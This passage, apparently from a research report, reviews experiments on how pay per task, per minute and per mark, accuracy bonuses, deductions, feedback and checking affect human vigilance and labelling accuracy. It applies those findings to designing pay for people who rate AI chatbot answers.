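The result also fitted the opportunity-cost account. When people earn money bit by bit, less is left to win as the task goes on, so they may lose interest. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016) therefore compared a prize that shrank with one that stayed the same size.

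The researchers recruited 36 people in two groups of 18. Participants watched photographs of cities and mountains fade into one another, with a new one about every 0.8 seconds. They had to press a button for each city, which made up 90% of the pictures, and not press it for mountains. They started each task with $18. In the small-loss version, every mistaken press on a mountain cost $0.25. In the large-loss version, only one mountain carried a penalty, and pressing for it cost the whole $18. A green outline briefly marked that mountain. The researchers told participants it would appear at a random time, but it always appeared after ten minutes, and the researchers analysed only the ten minutes before it.

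Participants kept the money attached to a mountain only if they didn't press the button for it and had pressed for the city before it. Without this rule, anyone could have kept the $18 by never pressing the button. An employer who pays raters only for the errors they find has a similar problem, because raters can earn the money by marking everything as an error.

One group started with the small-loss version and the other with the large-loss version. Esterman and colleagues then ran two more groups of 18 to find out why the order mattered. They calculated d′ for each two-minute stretch and fitted a straight line to those values to get the change per minute.

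| People analysed | First task | Change in d′ per minute | Second task | Change in d′ per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Small losses | −0.08 | One large loss | −0.01 |
| 17 | One large loss | −0.105 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| 18 | No money | −0.105 | One large loss | −0.003 |
| 18 | One large loss | −0.033 | One large loss | +0.017 |

A decline of 0.08 a minute lowers d′ by 0.8 in ten minutes, slightly more than the drop in the example when the rater missed three false citations in ten instead of one. In all three groups that faced the large loss in their second task, the decline was too small to distinguish from zero. Practice alone can't explain this, because d′ still fell by 0.07 a minute in the group that did the small-loss version second.

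The evidence is much weaker for beginners. In one group that started with the large loss, performance declined as fast as it did among people with no money at stake, while in the other it declined by only 0.033 a minute. The average of the two is about 0.07, roughly the same as under small losses. Esterman and Rothlein left out this qualification when they later wrote that a looming reward "eliminated" the decline. Professional raters are practised, so the results from the second task are probably a better guide to them.

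The idea that small losses failed because the prize shrank can be right only if people respond to the total still at stake. Each mountain was worth $0.25 throughout, so someone who considered only the next picture had no reason to let up.

Under the large loss, the next mountain may have become worth more as the task went on. The task lasted 12 minutes and contained about 90 mountains. For someone who knew this, the first mountain had a 1-in-90 chance of being the one that cost $18, so it was worth about $0.20. After ten minutes, with about 15 mountains left, the next one was worth about $1.20. People doing their second task had a better idea of how long it would last, which could be why the threat worked more reliably on them. Those who did the large-loss version twice had also seen the green outline appear near the end of their first task. Their reaction times became steadier as the second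 task went on.

If this is right, a hidden gold question holds a rater's attention best when the rater knows that one is still to come. Gold questions scattered at a steady rate through a day's work are more like the $0.25 mountains. The stakes would also be hard to copy, because the $18 depended on about ten minutes' work and is more than the median American data worker in the union's survey earned in an hour.

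### Pay after two hours of work

Hopstaken, van der Linden and colleagues (2015), in *A multifaceted investigation of the link between mental fatigue and task disengagement*, tested whether rewards could restore tired people's performance on an n-back task, in which people see a series of items and have to notice when one matches the item a set number of places earlier. Performance fell over two hours, as did pupil size, which increases with mental effort. Both recovered when the researchers raised the rewards, which should not happen if tired people have run out of mental energy. A companion paper, *The window of my eyes* (2015), also found that sufficient reward restored the pupil's response in tired people. In *Shifts in attention during mental fatigue* (2016), the same group concluded that a trade-off between effort and reward explained the changes better than a finite store of energy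 running out.

These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of depletion theory. But if money would have helped just as much at the start, the late improvement doesn't show that money has a special effect on fatigue. To distinguish such an effect from a general benefit of pay, researchers need to offer the same reward early and late in the task.

In *Dissociable Effects of Reward on P300 and EEG Spectra*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had twenty people identify the middle letter in strings of Ms and Ns for two hours and twenty minutes without a break. The researchers paid them for correct answers between minutes 20 and 40 and again between minutes 100 and 120.

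Early in the session, accuracy was 93% without pay and 94% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Late in the session, it was 88% without pay and 94% with it. With pay, tired people were therefore as accurate as fresh ones, at least for twenty minutes. One sign of fatigue remained even with pay. The P300, a brain response to the letters, took about 507 milliseconds to peak early in the session, but late in the session it took 557 without pay and 555 with it.

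Participants kept their bonuses only if their average accuracy in the paid periods exceeded 90%. They were already above that when fresh, which may be why pay had little effect early on. If raters already meet the standard in the morning, a bonus for the last part of a shift might improve accuracy more than the same money spread over the whole day. But raters might then save their effort for the paid hours. Liu and colleagues could not rule out that their participants did this, because they told them in advance that some periods would carry a bonus.

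### Bonuses and deductions

Employers can describe the same payment as a bonus for good work or as a deduction for bad work. People usually dislike losing money more than they like gaining it, so describing the payment as a deduction might make workers more attentive.

Massar, Pu and colleagues (2020), in *Losses Motivate Cognitive Effort More Than Gains in Effort-Based Decision Making*, asked thirty students to stop a running counter as soon as it appeared. After an unpaid ten-minute run, the students did two paid runs. In one, they earned 10 cents for each response faster than their median in the unpaid run. In the other, they received $8 and lost 10 cents for each slower response. Both kinds of pay made them faster, with no difference between the two. They beat the target on 59.9% of trials for gains and 60.1% for losses. They also slowed down over the ten minutes of every run, and neither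 kind of pay detectably changed how quickly they slowed. A second experiment with thirty other people, which mixed gains and losses within the same run, gave the same results.

The wording did matter when people decided how much work to take on. Massar and colleagues let them choose between one more minute of the task and up to thirty more minutes, with more money for the longer stint. People were more willing to choose the longer stint when the short one meant losing money they already had. An employer who replaced a bonus with a deduction might therefore get longer hours from raters but not closer attention. Deductions might still improve performance on demanding mental work, as losses did on the hardest level of an n-back task.

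Larger rewards seem to improve performance further. Byrne, Kokmotou and colleagues (2020), in *The cortical oscillatory patterns associated with varying levels of reward*, offered 0, 1 or 10 pence for each fast response, and people reacted faster when the reward was higher. But they paid only for speed, whereas a rater's errors may come from answering too fast.

Some of the benefit may come from an automatic response to reward, rather than a calculation about money. Trach, deBettencourt and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards Transiently and Automatically Enhance Sustained Attention*, interrupted a fast colour-sorting task with guesses between two shapes. In their first experiment, a successful guess earned two stars and a point, which had no cash value and did not depend on how well the person sorted colours. People still sorted more attentively for some seconds after a success than after a failure.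 The researchers found similar effects in two further experiments, including one that rewarded people without asking them to choose anything. A "correct" message after a gold question might improve raters' attention in a similar way, but the effect would wear off long before the end of a typical item.

### Feedback and goals without money

Robison and colleagues found that people could sometimes hold their attention steady without extra pay. Their participants watched for a briefly flashed 0 among Ds and backward Ds. After each block of about a minute and a half, both groups had a ten-second pause, but only one group saw its accuracy score.

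In the first experiment, with 595 students, d′ fell by 0.17 per block without feedback and by 0.03 with it. Part of the difference came from an improvement just after the first score appeared. When the researchers left out the first block, the estimated effect of feedback on the decline shrank from 0.48 standard deviations to 0.19. In a second experiment, 99 students did the task for 18 minutes. Performance declined in both groups, but less in the group with feedback.

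A third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, found no effect. These students scored higher on reasoning tests, and in the combined data, feedback helped mainly people with lower scores. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the university and setting had also changed, so ability is only a possible explanation.

Robison and colleagues suspect that feedback works by showing people that their attention is slipping, which more able people may notice for themselves. Feedback did not make participants in the third experiment feel more motivated, but it did not improve their performance either. Several older experiments found that false feedback, unrelated to how people were doing, also helped. That would be odd if people needed accurate information to correct themselves, and it suggests that merely believing someone is tracking their performance has an effect.

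Goals may help in a similar way. Strayer, Robison and Unsworth (2023) found that specific, difficult goals reduced lapses of attention and the decline over time. An employer could ask raters to catch nine in ten planted errors and show them their score every half hour. This would be much cheaper than staking $18 on ten minutes' work, though it would still require questions with known answers.

### When errors are rare

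People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment from the 1960s in which people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and reported when one disk was slightly larger than the rest. These targets made up between 2% and 36% of rows. When targets were more common, people caught a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms. Over the session, people grew more reluctant to report a target, especially when targets were rare, but their d′, a measure of how well they could tell targets from other rows, did not fall.

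This reluctance can be sensible. Someone who wants to keep the cost of their mistakes as low as possible should mark an item only if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one, where

β = (sound items / faulty items) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Suppose both kinds of mistake cost the rater with a d′ of 2.56 the same. If half of all citations are false, β is 1, and the rater's best policy catches 90% of the false ones. If only 2% are false, β is 49, and the best policy catches about 41%. The rater can tell false citations from sound ones equally well in both cases, but the best policy catches a smaller share in the second because doubtful citations are nearly always sound.

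An employer could cancel this out by penalizing a miss 49 times as heavily as a false alarm. The rater would again catch 90% of false citations, but would also mark 10% of the sound ones. Because sound citations far outnumber false ones, precision would fall from about 76% to 16%, and someone would have to check all the extra marks. The penalties would raise recall at the expense of precision, without making the rater any better at telling false citations from sound ones.

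Massar and colleagues used the same principle in their n-back task, where a quarter of the letters were targets. They paid 6 cents for a correct response to a target and 2 cents for a correct response to any other letter, so that people had no financial reason to favour either answer. They kept this ratio throughout, so their results don't show how much such payments change people's behaviour.

Gold questions are another solution. If the employer adds nine planted errors to every hundred citations, about 10% of the citations will be false instead of 2%. If both mistakes cost the same, a rater following the best policy will then catch about 66% of the false citations, including those that weren't planted, as long as the rater can't tell which are which.

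Feedback can also counteract a growing reluctance to report targets. In the first two experiments by Robison and colleagues, people became less willing to do so as the session went on, but the change was smaller among those who were shown their scores. The score was the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so people could not improve it just by reporting targets more often. However, targets made up a sixth of the trials, whereas a rater might see only one false citation in fifty.

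### From button presses to reading

Esterman's participants made about 750 decisions in ten minutes, while a GlobalLogic rater with 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate 500 words might not finish one. A participant who lost attention for a second could miss a mountain picture, but a rater whose mind wanders can reread the sentence. Raters also control their pace within their time limits, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that people do better when they control the pace of a task. A rater's more serious failures probably come from deciding not to look something up. That is more obviously a choice than missing a picture is, so pay may influence it more, though none of these experiments tested this.

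The decline in attention may also be smaller in some real jobs. Hemmerich and colleagues mention a study of people reading mammograms that found no fall in sensitivity over time, and they suggest that the high stakes may have helped. Some critics argue that laboratory studies create the decline by making people watch something they have no reason to care about. However, studies of automated driving have found drivers get worse at noticing critical events even in realistic conditions. Rating chatbot answers for a client whose name is secret may be more like the laboratory task than like reading mammograms.

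The experiments with money were also small. Esterman and colleagues chose groups of 18 because five earlier studies had found effects averaging 1.18 standard deviations. Robison and colleagues tested 595 people and found that feedback had an effect less than half that size. If the effect of money is about as large as that of feedback, a comparison between two groups of 18 would detect it only about three times in ten, and the studies that did detect it would tend to overestimate it.

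Most participants were students, and most tasks lasted ten to twenty minutes. Esterman and colleagues accept that the decline might also have appeared under the large loss if the task had lasted longer. In the two-hour experiments, extra money came after a long stretch without it, and the session ended soon afterwards. A rater who is offered the same bonus every afternoon for weeks has time to get used to it.

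## Searching star data under pay per task, per minute and per mark

The laboratory tasks mostly set the pace for people, whereas raters can decide how long to spend on an item, within their time limits. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) studied a search task that people could do at their own speed. Mechanical Turk workers all searched the same kind of data, but some were paid per task, some per minute and some for each target they marked.

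### Planted planets in real data

The task came from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers look for planets around distant stars. A planet passing in front of its star, called a transit, blocks a little of the light. The Kepler space telescope measured each star's brightness about every half hour, and a transit appears in the data as a dip lasting from two hours to a few dozen hours. To a distant observer, Jupiter would dim the Sun by about 1% and Earth by only 0.01%. Small dips are hard to pick out because stars also vary in brightness on their own and the telescope makes measurement errors.

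Each worker saw a graph of one star's brightness over about 35 days. They could zoom in, and they drew a box around anything that looked like a transit. They could then go on to another graph or stop for good.

The researchers could measure accuracy because they knew where many of the transits were. The Planet Hunters team had added up to six simulated transits to each of 250 graphs of real data, and the researchers mixed these with 750 graphs that had no known transits. A mark counted as correct if its centre fell inside a transit. Recall was the share of transits that workers marked, and precision was the share of marks that were correct. The easiest simulated transits were five times as deep as the typical noise in the graph, and the hardest were about as deep as the noise.

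None of the three kinds of pay depended on accuracy, so workers could have earned money without looking at the graphs. Mao and colleagues blocked the most obvious ways to do this. Workers had to spend at least five seconds on each graph and could make no more than eight marks on it. Three minutes of inactivity ended the session, and nobody could work for more than an hour or see more than 200 graphs.

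### Making the wages equal

Mao and colleagues first used the volunteers' past behaviour to set rates that would pay each group the same per hour. If one group earned much more than another, a difference in care might come from the amount of pay rather than what it was for. At the volunteers' speed, $0.0557 per graph, $0.0453 per mark and $0.08 per minute would each have come to $4.80 an hour.

The paid workers were much faster than the volunteers. In a pilot with 216 sessions, those paid per graph averaged $8.06 an hour and those paid per mark $10.99, with some making over $30. Workers began comparing their earnings on forums, and some wondered why others found the task so well paid. The researchers then cut both rates, asked people not to discuss the task, and recruited 356 new workers.

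| Basis of pay | Earnings per hour | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.0331 per task | $5.58 | 21 | 1.38 | 0.454 | 0.660 |
| $0.08 per minute | $4.80 | 35 | 1.35 | 0.497 | 0.713 |
| $0.0197 per mark | $4.80 | 28 | 1.90 | 0.485 | 0.635 |
| Unpaid volunteers | – | – | 1.25 | 0.518 | 0.656 |

Workers paid per minute spent 62% longer on each graph than those paid per task, and had higher recall and precision. They seem to have been better at telling transits from noise, presumably because they looked for longer. If they had only been more willing to mark doubtful dips, recall would have risen but precision would have fallen. They were inactive for 15% of the session on average, compared with 10% under pay per task, but even excluding idle time they spent about 50% longer on each graph.

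Pay per minute brought a modest improvement, with about four more transits found in every hundred, but each graph cost about 4.6 cents, compared with 3.3 cents under pay per task. With the difference, an employer paying per task could have a second worker look at 40% of the graphs. This would match the recall of pay per minute if the second workers found one in five of the transits that the first had missed, although they would also add false marks. A second look would help less if hurried workers all miss the same transits.

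The effect on speed also differed between the two rounds. In the pilot, workers on $0.08 a minute took 27 seconds per graph, only 10% longer than those paid per task. In the second round they took 35 seconds at the same rate. Something other than pay must have changed, perhaps the mix of workers or what they had read on the forums, so the 62% gap is a poor guide to how much hourly pay would slow people down elsewhere.

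### The faintest dips

Accuracy fell in all the paid groups as the dips became fainter. On the easy graphs, workers paid per minute had the highest recall. On the hardest graphs, the volunteers and the workers paid per mark found the most dips, and the workers paid per task found by far the fewest. Precision also fell most steeply under pay per task.

This makes sense, because a flat fee gives workers no reason to spend extra time on a difficult graph. If raters behave the same way, pay per task will do the most harm when answers contain subtle errors, and an employer who tests raters with obvious mistakes will underestimate that harm.

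The volunteers had higher overall recall than any paid group. Their precision was lower than that of workers paid per task or per minute on the easiest graphs, but higher than that of workers paid per task or per mark on the hardest. These differences can't all be credited to the absence of pay. Planet Hunters had a core of keen amateur astronomers, some of whom wrote their own software to analyse the data, while the paid workers had only a short tutorial. The volunteers also used a different interface, and the researchers had used the volunteers' results to remove especially confusing graphs, which may have raised the volunteers' scores.

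### Paying for every flaw reported

Paying per mark is like paying a rater for each flaw they report. Workers paid per mark made 41% more marks per graph than those paid per minute but found slightly fewer transits.

The fall in precision from 0.713 to 0.635 probably understates the problem, because the figures seem to cover only the graphs with simulated transits. If they covered all the graphs, workers would have correctly marked more transits than the data contained. Judging by recall and precision, workers paid per mark made only about 10% more marks on the graphs with transits than workers paid per minute. Most of their extra marks must therefore have been on graphs without transits, where every mark was wrong. An employer who tested raters only on answers with planted errors would similarly miss raters who flag errors in sound answers, so the test should also include answers known to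 be sound.

The extra marks may have been honest. Mao and colleagues suggested beforehand that someone paid per mark might unconsciously "see" more transits when the data were ambiguous. A rater paid per flaw could likewise come to see a slightly vague sentence as a real fault.

Finding flaws in text differs from finding transits. A simulated transit is either there or not, and no graph had more than six, whereas an essay has no fixed number of flaws and a reviewer may be unable to prove that a complaint about its tone is wrong. Flaws also vary in importance, so a flat payment for each one rewards reporting three typos more than spending ten minutes checking one suspicious claim. On the other hand, raters often have to explain what is wrong, which takes more effort than drawing a box and makes flaws slower to invent and easier for a reviewer to reject. Pay per flaw can't be used when a rater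 only chooses the better of two answers, because the rater reports no flaws to count.

### Quitting for fear of rejection

Workers could have earned much more than they did. A worker paid per task who spent the minimum five seconds on each graph would have earned about $24 an hour and reached the 200-graph limit in under 17 minutes. The average worker in that group spent four times as long on each graph.

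When the researchers asked people why they had stopped, many said they were unsure whether their work was good enough. One worker would have continued but "did not want my HIT to be rejected" (a HIT is a job on Mechanical Turk). A rejection could also keep them from getting other jobs, so some people did a little and waited to see whether the employer would accept it. Others seemed to care about the quality of the data for its own sake. Very few said they had stopped because they had reached a target for time or earnings.

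This supports Ho and colleagues' argument that workers on Mechanical Turk treat even a flat fee as partly conditional on quality. All three paid groups could fear rejection, so that fear doesn't explain the differences between them, though it may have made them smaller. Pay per task could do more harm where raters think nobody will check their work. Fear of rejection can also do harm if it drives away the people who worry most about quality and leaves more of the work to those who don't.

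The experiment can't show whether any of these pay schemes keeps people careful for long. Each person took part once, and the median session lasted between 9 and 18 minutes, depending on the group. Mao and colleagues compared average accuracy and didn't compare accuracy early and late in a session. They also didn't test bonuses for accuracy, so pay per minute was the best of three schemes that all paid the same for good and bad work.

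### Paying for a finished batch

Employers who pay per task can also change when they pay. In a 2009 study that Mao and colleagues summarise, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts paid some crowdworkers for each task and others only after they completed a bundle of tasks. Those paid by the bundle put in more effort and completed more tasks.

Simply paying more did not have the same benefit. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction* describes an experiment in which Watts and a colleague asked people to put shuffled traffic-camera pictures back in order. People who were paid more did more of the work, but they were no more accurate.

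Paying by the batch gives people a reason to finish the batch. Someone who stops after eight tasks out of ten gets nothing, so doing the last two earns the whole payment. But because the payment depends only on finishing, it gives people no reason to do each task better.

In *Pay It Backward*, Ikeda and Bernstein (2016) tested batch payment over twenty days with mobile phone customers in Japan. An app asked people several times a day to fill in a short survey about their phone signal. One group earned ¥50 for each survey and another earned ¥500 for every ten. People paid per survey completed 49% of the requests, while those paid in batches completed 57%. Both rates fell by about seven percentage points over the twenty days.

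The researchers also checked a sample of answers against the phones' locations. About 89% were correct under both kinds of pay, but each group had only about twenty people, so the researchers could have missed a difference of several percentage points. Most people said they would prefer to be paid per task, with good reason, since anyone who stopped after nine surveys in a batch was paid for none of them.

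### Pay per task when someone checks

In *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013) compared pay for time with pay per task over a longer period. They had 59 students in Shenzhen type questionnaire answers into a computer in three-and-a-half-hour shifts. For seven working days, the students earned 50 yuan a day. For the next ten, they earned 1.2 yuan per questionnaire, minus a fine for errors if a manager checked their work. Someone with an error rate of 4% would lose 6% of that day's pay. The researchers already had a corrected copy of the data, so they could count every error, including those the managers never saw.

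Each day, managers checked each student in the morning shift with a 50% chance and each student in the afternoon shift with a 10% chance. When pay per task began, output rose by 12% among the lightly checked afternoon students, and their error rate rose from 3.54% to 3.69%. Among the strictly checked morning students, output rose by 8% and the error rate fell from 3.54% to 3.37%. Both changes in error rate were small and neither is conclusive alone, but the difference between them was statistically significant.

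The result fits the multitask model, which predicts that pay per task harms accuracy when the employer can't trace mistakes. Heywood and colleagues also mention a 2010 experiment by Lan Shi in which pay per task raised the output of workers thinning trees without lowering quality. Those workers had to redo trees that failed an inspection.

Strict checking did not help while the students earned a fixed daily wage. Managers reprimanded those who did badly but did not fine them. The strictly checked group typed 20% less than the other group and made errors at the same rate. The researchers suggest that the checks may have discouraged them, but the strictly checked students always worked in the morning and the others in the afternoon, so the time of day could also have mattered. Because everyone started on the daily wage, some of the later rise in output may have come from practice.

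Pay per task might even improve quality by changing what workers believe about the employer. Al-Ubaydli and Andersen found in laboratory and field experiments that it could produce more and better work than a fixed wage, because workers took it as a sign that the employer was good at monitoring them. This effect seems less likely on Mechanical Turk, where pay per task is the norm and workers can infer little from it about a particular employer.

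### Hourly pay in annotation

Recent advice on labelling data mostly favours hourly pay. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement between annotators, recommends setting hourly rates from observed completion times and paying more for complex items. *When Reviewers Lock Horn* (2023), a dataset of contradictions between scientific peer reviews, paid annotators by the hour because some reviews took much longer to understand than others. It also limited them to six hours a day to prevent fatigue. It shows that hourly pay is practical, but it had no group on pay per task, so it can't show whether hourly pay gave better labels.

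Companies that sell data labelling disagree about how to pay raters. Mercor generally recommends hourly pay, at least at the start of a project, and says many of the top AI labs it works with have adopted it. *Should You Pay Per Task or By Hour?*, published by the vendor Pareto, reports that expert labellers prefer pay per task. Both could be right, since the fastest experts earn more when paid per task, whether or not their labels are better. Neither preference measures accuracy, and vendors also have a commercial interest in how clients pay.

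Raters paid by the hour may still be pressured to rush if the developer pays the vendor per task. micro1, another data vendor, warns that this arrangement gives the vendor a strong incentive to hurry its annotators and deliver the lowest quality the contract allows.

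## Bonuses and feedback in proofreading and image labelling

The workers who searched star data earned the same whether their marks were right or wrong. Ho and colleagues offered Mechanical Turk workers a bonus for accurately finding spelling mistakes in an article, a job closer to checking an AI answer, and the bonus helped. Researchers at Amazon later offered workers a bonus for each face they marked correctly in a photograph, and accuracy fell sharply. Showing workers the right answer straight after some of the photographs did help.

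### A dollar for finding typos

The articles were 500 to 700 words long, about the length of the responses that GlobalLogic's raters check. The researchers planted 20 common misspellings in each one. Workers had to give the line number, the misspelled word and the correct spelling. Everyone saw the same preview and the same $0.50 base pay before accepting the job. The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of six groups only after they had accepted, so a generous offer couldn't attract a different kind of worker.

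The groups combined three bonus schemes with two kinds of base pay. Some workers heard nothing about a bonus, some got an extra $1 whatever they did, and some earned an extra $1 if they found 75% of the typos that other workers found. Within each scheme, the researchers promised some workers their base pay if they found at least one typo, which was easy because the first one came before the third line. The rest got no such promise, as is usual on Mechanical Turk.

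A thousand people took part. Among those without the promise, workers with the accuracy bonus found 1.3 more typos on average than workers with no bonus. The unconditional $1 also raised the average by 1.3. The accuracy bonus cost less for each extra typo found, about $0.36 compared with $0.77 for the unconditional payment, because only about 47% of workers earned it.

The evidence for both gains is moderate, with p-values of 0.042 and 0.036 from one-sided tests, which can detect only a difference in the expected direction. Ho and colleagues counted only the real typos that people found, so their results don't show whether the bonus also led to more false corrections.

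### Fear of rejection

The promise of base pay made people less thorough. Workers who had the promise found 1.5 fewer typos than those who didn't when neither group got a bonus, and 1.3 fewer when both got the unconditional $1.

Ho and colleagues infer that fear of rejection already makes ordinary pay per task work partly as outcome-based pay. In their model, a worker chooses the quality of work, q, that gives the highest value of

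p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base pay, b is the bonus and c(q) is the time and trouble it takes to do work of quality q. The two probabilities are the worker's guesses of how likely each payment is at that quality.

Suppose a worker thinks that careful proofreading raises the chance of acceptance from 80% to 95%. Being careful then adds 7.5 cents to the worker's expected pay when $0.50 is at stake, and 22.5 cents when $1.50 is at stake. If it takes 15 cents' worth of time, the worker will be careful only at the higher pay, even though the employer has said nothing about accuracy. If payment is certain, being careful doesn't increase the worker's pay.

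Other evidence suggests that workers do think about rejection. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and kept 148 of 207 responses after removing spam and incomplete ones. Workers were anxious to protect their approval rates and resented unexplained rejections. About 40% said an employer's record of approving work affected how much effort they made.

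Fear of rejection can't fully explain the proofreading results, however. The differences that Ho and colleagues report imply that, even among workers who had the promise, those who got the unconditional $1 found about 1.5 more typos. In the model, raising a payment that workers are sure to get should change nothing. Perhaps they didn't fully believe the promise, or they worked harder because the pay seemed generous. Besides removing fear, the promise may have suggested that the employer didn't expect much, because workers had to find only one typo to qualify.

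Ho and colleagues tested whether extra pay improves work because workers want to repay an unexpected bonus. They invited 800 people to decide whether the pictures in each of twenty pairs were identical. One group earned $0.50, another was promised $1.50 from the start, and a third accepted the job for $0.50 and then learned of an extra $1. Both better-paid groups got more pairs right than the first, with no significant difference between them, so surprise doesn't seem to matter. This doesn't rule out gratitude, since people can be grateful for good pay they knew about in advance. A fourth group, which could earn a $1 bonus for getting 80% of the pairs right, did better than all the others.

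In the proofreading experiment, guaranteeing base pay made no detectable difference to how many typos workers found when they could also earn the accuracy bonus. If the guarantee had no effect on those workers, the bonus led people with guaranteed base pay to find about 2.8 more typos, more than twice the increase among people without the guarantee. Raters on hourly contracts usually know they will be paid for the hours they work, so an accuracy bonus might improve their work more than that of crowdworkers who already fear rejection.

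### The size of the bonus and the standard for earning it

In a follow-up with 451 workers, Ho and colleagues varied the bonus for finding 75% of the typos. A bonus of $0.05 had little or no effect. Across all the groups, workers found 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar of bonus, but most of the benefit was reached at $0.50, and doubling the bonus to $1 added little. Crowding out predicts that a very small bonus will make performance worse. The researchers reported no such harm, although with a little over 100 people in each group, they could have missed a small drop.

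They also varied the standard for earning a $1 bonus, with 585 workers. Workers who had to find 25% of the typos that others found caught 1.1 more typos than those with no bonus, and those who had to find 75% caught 1.2 more. The result for the 100% standard was too uncertain to distinguish from either no bonus or the 75% standard. Some workers may have given up because they thought they couldn't reach 100%.

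Workers offered a bonus for finding five typos found 1.9 fewer than workers who had to find 25% of what others found, and about 0.8 fewer than workers offered no bonus. The fixed target was at least as demanding, since each article contained 20 typos and the 25% standard could never require more than five. Workers with the fixed target didn't stop reading any earlier, but they may have read less closely once they had found five. Workers with the 25% standard didn't know how many typos there were, so they had a reason to keep looking.

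An employer who tells raters they must catch five errors to earn a bonus may therefore get fewer errors caught than one who offers no bonus. Keeping the number vague has its own drawback, since many of the people who searched star data stopped because they couldn't tell whether their work was good enough. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying crowdworkers in studies of human decisions made with AI, lists thresholds alongside another option, which is to pay more for each improvement in accuracy. With that kind of bonus, raters can always earn more by taking extra care.

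### Tasks that reward extra effort

The same $1 bonus produced no clear improvement on two other jobs. In one, 220 people transcribed two images of handwriting. Some could earn the bonus by getting 90% of the words right in one of the images, without knowing which. Workers with no bonus averaged 95.2%, so there was little room to improve. On the harder image, the bonus group scored 93.5% and those without it 92.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

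In the other, 400 people transcribed ten five-second recordings of speakers with heavy accents. Workers without a bonus got only 75.4% of the words right, so there was plenty of room to improve. Bonuses with standards of 80%, 85% and 90% all made no detectable difference. In a word-by-word comparison, the 85% group did better on 52 words and the group without a bonus did better on 44, which is roughly what chance would produce. A one-dollar bonus probably doesn't help people make out a word they still can't understand after a few tries.

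The bonus worked only on effort-responsive jobs, where people who took longer did better. Ho and colleagues explained this by how much effort helps on each job, using time as a rough measure of effort. In proofreading, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found, and in comparing pictures, with 0.17 more correct answers. In the two transcription jobs, time and accuracy had no significant relationship.

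The time figures also help explain why the size of the bonus mattered. If each extra minute really leads a worker to find 0.42 more typos, finding 1.3 more takes about three minutes. The researchers set the base pay to provide about $6 an hour, so that time is worth about 31 cents. A 5-cent bonus could never cover that. A $1 bonus covers it if the extra work raises the chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while a $0.50 bonus requires an increase of 62 points.

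Before spending money on bonuses, an employer can run a small trial at flat pay to see whether raters who take longer are more accurate. This comparison can mislead, because slower raters may be more conscientious or may find the job hard. A more reliable trial would ask some raters, chosen at random, to spend longer on each item. Extra time would probably make raters more accurate at checking whether a citation exists. It might not help them judge which of two jokes is funnier, a task with no agreed answer to measure accuracy against.

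### Why earlier studies of bonuses disagreed

Research on crowdworkers had produced contradictory advice about bonuses. In a 2011 experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, Christopher Harris asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate how well résumés fitted a job. Workers earned 6 cents for each rating and, in one version, another 6 cents if their rating matched a hiring expert's. With the bonus, workers rated more accurately and spent longer on each résumé. Also in 2011, Aaron Shaw and colleagues found that bonuses had little effect, but they had offered only 3 cents on top of a 30-cent payment.

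*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) found that the size of the bonus made no difference to performance. Workers did two short tasks in a row, either clicking a moving button as fast as they could or finding five differences between two pictures. Each task paid 1 cent, plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for reaching a target. Each group had 100 people, and those offered 32 cents did no better than those offered 4.

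The size of the bonus relative to base pay can reconcile these results. Shaw's bonus was a tenth of the base, as was the 5-cent bonus that had little effect on proofreading. Harris's bonus equalled the base. Yin and colleagues' smallest bonus was four times the base, and they had no group without a bonus, so all their workers may have been trying about as hard as they were willing to. The kind of task doesn't explain the disagreement, because Yin's workers and Ho's both looked for differences between pictures.

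Yin and colleagues found that changing the bonus between the two tasks affected people's work. People whose bonus rose from 4 cents to 32 improved more from the first task to the second than people whose bonus stayed at 4 cents. When the bonus fell from 32 cents to 4, the number of differences people found dropped by 0.62 more than it did for those who stayed at 4 cents. People seem to have judged the second bonus against the first, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

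A pay cut in the middle of a rating project could therefore do more harm than a low rate from the start. But the cut for Yin's workers was much larger than Mercor's reduction from $21 an hour to $16, and they felt its effects for only a few minutes.

### Marking every face in a photograph

In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues studied a job in which some items take far more work than others. Mechanical Turk workers had to draw a box around every face in a photograph. The 140 photographs had between one and 14 faces, with ten photographs for each number, and the researchers already had correct boxes for all of them. The work of checking AI answers varies similarly, since one answer may contain a single factual claim and another may contain 14.

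Each box's score was the area it shared with the correct box, as a percentage of the total area the two covered. A perfect box scored 100 and a missed face scored 0, and a photograph's score was the average over its faces. The score therefore depended on both the share of faces found and how closely the boxes fit them.

At first, 24 workers marked faces in photographs for a fixed price of $0.16 per photograph with up to seven faces and $0.44 per photograph with more. As the number of faces grew, workers missed a larger share of them and their accuracy fell. The researchers therefore tried to match pay more closely to effort, or to even out the effort. They collected three responses to each photograph for every method.

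| Method | What workers earned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $0.16 or $0.44 for each photograph | 73.7 |
| Pay adjusted to the number of faces | $0.04 for each face in the photograph | 69.1 |
| Bonus after the task | $0.04, plus a bonus that brought the total to $0.04 for each correct face | 59.5 |
| Job split up, using known face locations | $0.08 for up to three faces | 67.5 |
| Job split up, after other workers located the faces | $0.08 for up to three faces | 71.7 |
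| Workers adding to one another's boxes in turn | $0.08 for up to three new faces | 55.6 |
| Visible gold | About $0.04 for each face | 75.5 |

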